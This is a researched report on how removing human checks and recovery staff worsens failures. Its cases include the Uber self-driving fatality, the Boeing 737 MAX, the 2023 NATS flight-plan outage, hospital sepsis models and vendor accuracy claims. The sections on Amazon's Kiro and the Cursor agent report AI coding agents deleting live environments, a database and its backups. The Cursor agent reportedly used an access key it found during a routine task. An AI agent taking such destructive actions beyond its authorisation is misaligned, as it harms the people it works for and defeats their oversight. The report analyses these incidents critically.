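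The next failure was in the braking. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they made the car wait one second before any emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. If it still could not avoid a collision afterwards, it would slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The design depended on the operator to handle the emergencies that the software could not, but the car alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact.

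Uber had limited both how hard the car could brake automatically and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that with these limits, the impact would still have been at about 34 miles per hour even without the one-second wait. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Uber solved both problems after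 the crash and left the Volvo system on.

A person could also have prevented the collision. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. When the operator looked up, the car was about 60 feet away and would have needed nearly 70 feet to stop with immediate full braking.

### What the operator was doing

Rafaela Vasquez had worked for Uber for nine months. She had completed three weeks of training, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance bonus. She had been around this route 73 times in self-driving mode.

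The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of her last trip, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the centre console. One glance, on the same stretch of road a lap earlier, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

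The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This fits the record better than tiredness from a long watch. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., before the car had reached the public road, so her attention had not worn down over the trip. She had probably learned from dozens of uneventful laps that the car could manage. She had to take over only once that night, for a few seconds. The board also found that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer, and Uber's cars were improving.

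Complacency does not fully explain a decision to stream a show. Other operators faced the same monotony, and several told Wired that they took pride in preventing crashes. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo from his car, said his lapse was not comparable to hers.

### The warning five days earlier

On 13 March, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving division, emailed executives and lawyers about the test programme. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that several operators seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). The cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles, and operators had to take over every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Miller urged the company to cut the fleet sharply and put a second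 operator back in every car.

Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's official records, which list only 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. He may have been counting minor damage and cars that people were driving by hand. But his main recommendation did not depend on the exact rate, and it concerned the safeguard Uber had removed five months earlier.

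Five days was very little time to retrain and reassign hundreds of people, but Uber could have paused testing immediately, as it did after the crash. The failure was foreseeable even without the email, because Uber's disciplinary records already showed that operators used their phones, and the research on monitoring went back decades.

### Who was held responsible

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced them all to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board determines causes and does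 not assign legal blame.

The criminal case concerned only the operator. In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended further investigation of Vasquez (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, a prosecutor told the court, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

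Uber settled with Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and laid off its staff there. But Wired reports that some employees were surprised that no leader lost their job over the crash. A month after prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, investors put $1 billion into its self-driving division.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can serve a similar purpose for an automated system. When the system fails, the nearest person absorbs the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because journalists and courts can easily see what the operator did in the last few seconds, while the decisions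 that led to that moment may have been made years earlier and involved dozens of people.

Elish's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, involved conventional automation. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another reading. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. In early headlines, journalists blamed human error and paid less attention to the misleading controls and to the managers who had left a known fault with the pipes unrepaired.

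Vasquez is a less clear-cut case. The plant's operators were trying to do their job with bad information, whereas she could see the road, had working brakes and broke a rule she knew. The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her position. But an attentive operator would have had several seconds to react, so it is hard to say she had no real control over the outcome.

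However, she had almost no control over the conditions that made inattention so likely and so dangerous. Uber decided that she would work alone, that the car would not warn her when it detected an emergency, that the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking would be off and that nobody would check the recordings. We can hold her responsible for looking away and also hold the company responsible for relying on her never to do so. With hundreds of operators each driving for hours, some would almost certainly be looking away at any given time, regardless of the rules.

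Uber's changes after the crash show how much it could have done beforehand. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again had two operators, and a new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. On the night of the crash, such a system could have reacted to the 26.5-second glance more than 23 minutes before the car hit Herzberg.

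## Losing the second check and the means of recovery

When Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, it restored an independent barrier, a safeguard that can still work when another has failed. Operators often serve as such a barrier, and they are often also the people who get a system running again after a failure that nobody caught. An organisation that removes them can lose both the second check and the means of recovery.

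### What an independent check is worth

If the machine's failures and the operator's misses are independent, the chance of an uncaught failure is the machine's chance of failing, p, times the operator's chance of missing the failure, q. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 20, then in a million operations the machine fails 1,000 times, and the operator catches 950 of those failures and misses 50.

If a person catches 950 of a machine's 1,000 failures, removing that person raises the number that get through from 50 to 1,000, or 20 times as many. In general, removing an independent check that misses a fraction q of failures multiplies uncaught failures by 1/q, so the machine's failure rate has to fall to q times its previous level to keep the risk the same. The organisation may not know how large the increase will be, because people who catch a problem early often leave no record of it.

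Independence means that whatever made the machine fail has no effect on the person's chance of noticing. In practice it often does have an effect. A broken sensor, for instance, may feed wrong data to both the software and the person's display. If a share c of the machine's failures also defeat the person, the probability of an uncaught failure becomes:

p × [c + (1 − c) × q]

The table keeps the same p and, except in the last row, the same q.

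| Arrangement | Uncaught failures in a million operations |
|---|---|
| Nobody watching | 1,000 |
| A fully independent person | 50 |
| A person, but one failure in ten defeats both | 145 |
| The same, with a person who never misses any other failure | 100 |

A common cause behind a tenth of the failures nearly triples the risk. Even a perfect observer cannot bring the number below 100, because reducing q does not change c. To reduce c, the organisation has to give the person a separate source of information.

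A second check can also do harm. In Austin, a stopped car drove past a school bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The formula omits such harm, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of adding a person.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had conventional software and two pilots. Boeing reduced the pilots' oversight of the software by leaving them without information and training. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which attributes the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy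 among its managers and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose back down by moving part of the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which air met it, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. If the pilot corrected this, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

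Boeing relied on the pilots to counter the effects of a faulty sensor. It assumed they would recognise the resulting movement as a kind of fault they had already trained for and respond within about four seconds, but it had left MCAS out of their manual. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

The pilots were also far from an independent check. The bad sensor that triggered MCAS also shook the control column in a false stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crew had to find the real problem among several misleading alerts. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS without these other alerts. In the terms used above, Boeing had estimated q as if c were zero. Another alert, meant to tell pilots that the two angle sensors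 disagreed, did not work on most of the planes.

Training could have helped, but Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. One selling point of the MAX was that existing 737 pilots could switch to it after a computer course, without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required a simulator. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of such a requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". The sales promise also gave Boeing a reason to say little about MCAS, because regulators might have asked for more training if it had drawn attention to MCAS as a new function.

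The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew encountered the same fault in the same plane, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. They cut power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. It is hard to tell how much the off-duty pilot contributed, but the flight shows that people could sometimes catch the failure.

After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, without naming MCAS. In December 2018 the agency estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian crash came three months later.

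Investigators know of three crews who met the fault in airline service, and only one landed. The sample is tiny, and two of the crews had never heard of MCAS, but it gives little support to the assumption that 99 in 100 crews would recover. The Ethiopian pilots cut power to the motor, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling operators about a hazard is not enough if they lack the time or the means to recover.

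Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant plane showed that the rules were flawed. Either way, the failure was foreseeable, because a standard hazard analysis covers the effects of a wrong sensor reading, and Boeing's test pilot had discovered those effects six years before the first crash.

### Britain's flight plans, 28 August 2023

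The British case also involved conventional software. NATS (En Route), the main provider of air traffic control in the United Kingdom, uses software to extract the British part of each flight plan and send it to controllers. Nobody died when this software failed, and NATS had not recently cut its staff, but it had matched staff numbers to a system that rarely failed. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel, explains how the software failed.

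An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, added more waypoints and sent the plan to Britain. The software then took these steps:

1. It found the point where the flight would enter British airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point and rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
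3. It tried a third, Deauville in France, whose code is DVL.
4. It found DVL in the original plan and accepted it. But there DVL meant Devil's Lake, in North Dakota.
5. It calculated that the flight would leave Britain long before entering it, and shut down so as not to send controllers bad data.

The backup system took over, received the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It therefore gave good protection against a broken computer but none against a plan that the software could not process. Frequentis Comsoft, the supplier, agreed in hindsight that the design should not have let a plan that had stopped the main system reach the backup.

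Until 2021 the software had a better fallback. NATS discovered in June 2024 that the original 2018 version would have detected that the result was nonsensical, passed that one plan to a person and continued processing the rest. Frequentis Comsoft, the supplier, rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the new version lacked this test. NATS had not known that the test existed, so it could not have noticed the loss. NATS's specification had also required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the supplier missed this requirement when writing the code.

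NATS and the supplier said they could not reasonably have found the problem beforehand, since the system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination. But some of those plans went through the 2018 version, which could have handled such a plan without stopping, so they are poor evidence about the version that failed. The industry also knew that some waypoints share names, as more than 3,000 do worldwide. Even without foreseeing the exact route, an engineer could have asked what happens to the backup when a single message stops the main system.

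### Six hours to restart

The people who could enter plans by hand were there to correct a few rejected ones. They had seven terminals and could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 an hour for the software at busy times. The timeline below condenses the one in the panel's review.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
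| 09:06 | Staff reach the specialist on call, who works remotely |
| 10:12 | They agree that the specialist should come in |
| 11:00 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | Staff contact a design expert, and the specialist starts a full restart |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out |
| 12:39 | The design expert joins a call with the supplier |
| 12:58 | The supplier tells staff how to isolate the bad plan |
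| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Specialists were on call at home for the public holiday. The one who responded could not do a full restart remotely and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. The restart then failed because the bad plan was still first in the queue and shut the system down again whenever it reconnected.

The order in which staff sought help probably mattered more than the journey. They went up the levels of expertise one at a time, as the procedure required, and reached the supplier after four hours. Nineteen minutes into the first call listed in the timeline, staff were isolating the plan on the supplier's instructions. Calling the supplier early might have saved more time than having the specialist on site. The panel also found that no single person was in charge of the response, that documents did not clearly show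 how the systems connected, and that staff had trouble verifying the specialist's password.

The shutdown protected flights by keeping the bad data from controllers, and NATS recorded no safety incidents as a direct result of the failure. But it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and cost roughly £75 million to £100 million.

NATS estimated that doing 80% of the software's work by hand would take about 200 more people and cost £10.75 million a year, and warned that they would make more errors. The panel accepted that this was not justified. Keeping specialists on site at all times would take another 102 engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. To cover that cost, they would have to prevent a failure of this size every four to nine years, and they would only have shortened this one. The panel instead recommended a cheaper option, having more specialists on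 site in the busy summer months.

Recovery may become harder still. NATS had hoped to replace the system in the 2000s but now expects to do so in 2030. The panel understands that the staff who know the old system well enough to sustain it will in effect have retired by then. An organisation can lose its means of recovery through retirement, without cutting any staff.

### Amazon's Kiro and the missing approval

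Some companies now let AI agents do this kind of work on live computer systems. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can run commands as well as suggest them. The best-known dispute about an agent concerns an outage that was not safety-critical. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, customers in one region of mainland China could not use AWS Cost Explorer for about 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The tool shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services.

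The Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and re-create the environment" (quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case, according to a repost of the newspaper's story, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

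Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it.

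The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the system by hand. But an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to delete a live system to fix a problem in it, so the permissions may have been too broad for an agent, even if they were safe enough for people. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which restores a second person's check whichever account is right.

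The parties also disagree about whether this happened more than once. The Decoder reports that several employees confirmed a second incident, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud business is entirely false.

In a later case, from April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a blog post and so a fairly weak source, adds that the agent had come across an access key during a routine task and that it also deleted the backups. If that is right, the company had the same problem as NATS, since one event took out both the system and its backup. A person supervising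 the agent almost certainly could not have stepped in within nine seconds, though requiring approval before the deletion could have prevented it.

### Hospitals, emergency lines and utilities

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a 2026 outage at a hospital, emergency line or utility to an AI agent. This is only mildly reassuring, because the cause of an outage is often unknown or unpublished. On 15 June 2026, for example, some 911 calls in Scott County, Iowa, dropped for about 30 minutes. The Scott Emergency Communications Center's *Scott County 911 Emergency Lines* (2026) gave no cause and did not mention AI. It said the problem might extend to several states and that staff were calling back everyone they had missed. This recovery depended on having enough people to make the calls.

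A series of American outages in November 2026 prompted much more speculation about AI. On 13 November the FAA halted takeoffs nationwide for about five hours. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that an update to the air traffic control network had caused a system crash. According to Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026), incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages. This was a common-cause failure in a safety-critical service, but neither explanation involves an AI agent.

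AI did apparently contribute to other outages that week, though indirectly. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies are rushing to repair them before attackers can use them. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched repairs to outages at several banks and in an internal National Security Agency system. One software executive told Forlini that the person approving a repair sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the repair will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

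In these cases a person still approves each change, but the check has weakened. If the number of repairs doubles and hurried reviewers miss twice the share of bad ones, four times as many bad repairs get through. Steinhauer still thinks the disruption is worth it, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. He expects the rush to slow once companies have fixed the underlying flaws.

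Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames executives for replacing experienced developers with AI-written code. The evidence for a single cause is weak. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports separate explanations for most of the outages, including old equipment and a months-old bug. Users reported more problems that week than in any other week of the past year, but there had been only three major outages in 30 days, compared with the usual five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, in which one overloaded part overloads the next, and had nothing to do with AI-written code. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, was more worried that companies had removed cross-checks, tests and other safeguards. Both could be right, because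 a cascade spreads further when nobody is there to interrupt it.

### Should an agent answer the alarm first?

Companies that run large computer systems keep engineers on call to respond to alarms, often at night. The software developer Boris Tane argues that AI agents can now do most of this work. In his plan, an agent investigates every alarm, fixes what it can and calls a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane has founded a company on this idea, so he has an interest in its success, but the benefits are plausible. An agent can start within seconds, and a rested engineer with a good summary may do better than one who has been answering false alarms all night.

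Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will fix many problems but worries about the ones they cannot fix. Tane assumes that an agent will recognise its limits and call somebody. Hochstein expects that sooner or later an agent will instead try a repair that makes things worse, then try others. People who arrive to help will then face the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, plus the effects of every failed repair. They may even have to work against an agent that is still making changes. The British system had a crude version of this problem in 2023, when the queue kept resending the plan that had caused the shutdown.

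Suppose a company has 1,000 alarms a year. Engineers resolve 950 of them in half an hour each and the other 50 in two hours each, for a total of 575 hours of disruption. An AI agent resolves the 950 in two minutes each, but its failed repairs stretch the other 50 to four hours each. Total disruption falls by about 60%, to 232 hours, even though the worst outages last twice as long.

An online shop should probably accept that trade-off, because its losses grow roughly in proportion to the hours of disruption. A hospital or an emergency line might not, because such services often have reserves, such as batteries or paper records, that cover a short outage, and the serious harm begins when these run out. NATS had four hours of flight data stored but thought it would have to restrict flights after about two, because staff could not keep the data up to date by hand. For a service like that, 50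 outages of four hours could be much worse than 1,000 short ones.

The company could get some of the benefit with less of the risk. It could have the agent diagnose the fault and leave the repair to a person, or limit the agent to changes that somebody can easily undo. It could also have the alarm call an engineer at the same time as the agent, so that nobody has to wait for the agent to report that it has failed. The engineer would then lose the undisturbed night that Tane promises. And the company could give people a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the system under repair.

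None of this helps if the engineers' repair skills have faded. *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an opinion article in Occupational Health & Safety, suggests that managers ask how well their organisation could recover from a mishap if its AI systems were unavailable for 30 days. It recommends rehearsing that situation with incomplete data.

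## What vendors claim and how buyers rely on it

Organisations often decide how many staff to keep before they have much experience with a new system, so they depend on the vendor's claims about it. Even a correct figure can lead to a bad decision, because the buyer usually needs to know something the vendor did not measure.

### From a test result to a staffing plan

Suppose a vendor reports that its software detects a dangerous complication with 90% accuracy, better than doctors do, and a hospital decides it can manage with fewer nurses at night. Five steps lead from the vendor's test to that decision:

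1. The vendor picks a test population. If it leaves out doubtful cases, the software will look better than it would on a ward.
2. The vendor picks a metric. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor one for rare conditions. If 2% of patients have the complication, software that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate.
3. Somebody sets the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm. Lowering it catches more sick patients but also causes more false alarms.
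4. The vendor compares the software with people. Doctors in such a test may see only the data that the software uses, while doctors on a ward can also examine the patient.
5. The hospital concludes that it needs fewer nurses.

The last step is the weakest because a test of software against doctors cannot show how cutting nurses would affect a ward that uses the software. The hospital also needs to know how long staff take to answer each alarm and what else the nurses notice on their rounds.

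### How an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms

Two numbers describe a detector better than its accuracy does. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. But staff who answer the alarms mainly need to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are right. It depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is:

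PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and the vendor tests it on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the complication. It flags 450 of the 500 patients with the complication and 50 of the 500 without it, so 90% of its alarms are correct.

The hospital then uses the software on 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the complication. It flags 180 of the 200 sick patients and 980 of the 9,800 others. Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms, or 16%, are right. The software works as well as it did in the test, but far more healthy patients can now set off a false alarm.

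| Base rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

If each alarm takes a nurse ten minutes, the 1,160 alarms take 193 hours. A manager who assumed that 90% of alarms would be right, as in the vendor's test, would have expected 200 alarms and 33 hours of work. The hospital may therefore need more nursing time after planning for less. Nurses may also start to ignore the alarms. If they skip half at random, the hospital acts on only 45% of the real cases.

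Frequent false alarms can be acceptable if each check is quick and a missed case could be fatal, but they are a poor reason to cut the staff who check them.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

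Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC does not depend on how common sepsis is or on the score that triggers an alarm, so a buyer cannot use it alone to work out how many alarms will be false.

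The best-known outside check is Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63.

At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709) while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 (about 12%) correctly flagged sepsis. Only 183 of those cases involved a patient who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whom they were not already treating promptly.

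Much of the gap between Epic's AUC and the researchers' came from how they defined sepsis and when it started. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to find the cases clinicians noticed, when they noticed them, although clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

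If a model raises a patient's score because a doctor has ordered a test for infection, the score partly reflects the doctor's suspicion and is not an independent check. The model may look accurate while doctors are watching closely, then get worse if the hospital cuts their time.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports the company's response in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. It said attending doctors and nurses would use a higher threshold, and that each hospital had to tune the model first. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

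The point about tuning is reasonable, and the benefit to 183 patients is real. But the researchers' threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing more than the 67% of cases already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

Other hospitals had trouble with the original model too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. In Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues' *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), the model caught about 15% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.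 The median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They calculated how each version would perform if its threshold were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

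| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its claim was broadly accurate. The revised model beat the original at every site. It also remained moderately accurate when the researchers counted only warnings that came before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which makes it more useful as a second check.

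It still produces many false alarms, as expected when few patients have sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of the visits analyzed involved sepsis, so even with a specificity of 96%, about four in five flagged patients did not develop it.

How accurate the model appears also depends heavily on the metric. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, 25% of the patients the model ever flagged developed sepsis, but only 4% of its individual high scores came within four hours of sepsis starting. Managers need the first figure to plan a watchlist, but if they expect nurses to respond to every alert, they need something closer to the second. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

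Hospitals cannot safely copy each other's thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no usable warning for any of them, it caught about 42% of all cases there rather than 60%. Some of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that staff needed no warning.

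All four health systems in the study had tuned the model to their own patients, so buyers cannot tell from the study how well the model works untuned. Staff also saw the alerts, which may have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

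### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that people walk through without emptying their pockets or bags. Schools bought them to find weapons without the queues and bag searches that metal detectors cause.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Evolv, alleging that it had misled schools about how well its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and about how much labour the scanners would save compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, the scanners missed some weapons and set off alarms for ordinary school items. In October 2022 a student at one school was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had not detected. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

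Most staffing plans could not handle that alarm rate. If 1,000 students arrive in half an hour, half of them set off an alarm, and each search takes a minute, the school needs about 17 people searching. It needs far fewer at the lower setting, but more knives may get through. A vendor that advertises both reliable detection and low labour costs should therefore show that the scanner achieves them at the same setting.

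Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. It paid no fine. The order bars it from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms or labour costs, and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The company said the case concerned past marketing language and did not challenge the basic effectiveness of its scanners.

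### Error rates in hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the patient's record.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. Paxton alleged that the error rates were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its error rate accurately. It paid no penalty but agreed to explain to customers how it defines and calculates such figures and to disclose known harmful uses of its products.

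Such a low rate is hard to establish. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. A company can check with software instead, but then it needs to know how many errors the software misses. A vendor can also lower its reported rate by counting fewer errors as severe.

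An overstated accuracy figure could reduce oversight even if no hospital cuts staff. A doctor who believes that only one summary in 100,000 contains a serious error has little reason to open the full record.

### Tesla's names for its software

People who buy a car with driver assistance also operate it, so if they overestimate the system, they can reduce oversight simply by looking away.

Tesla sold its driver assistance under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, although a person had to supervise both systems at all times. In 2022, California's DMV accused the company of misleading advertising. Tesla's disclaimers told drivers to stay attentive, but the DMV argued that they contradicted the product names and did not make those names accurate.

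An administrative law judge agreed that the marketing was misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain. It had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences.

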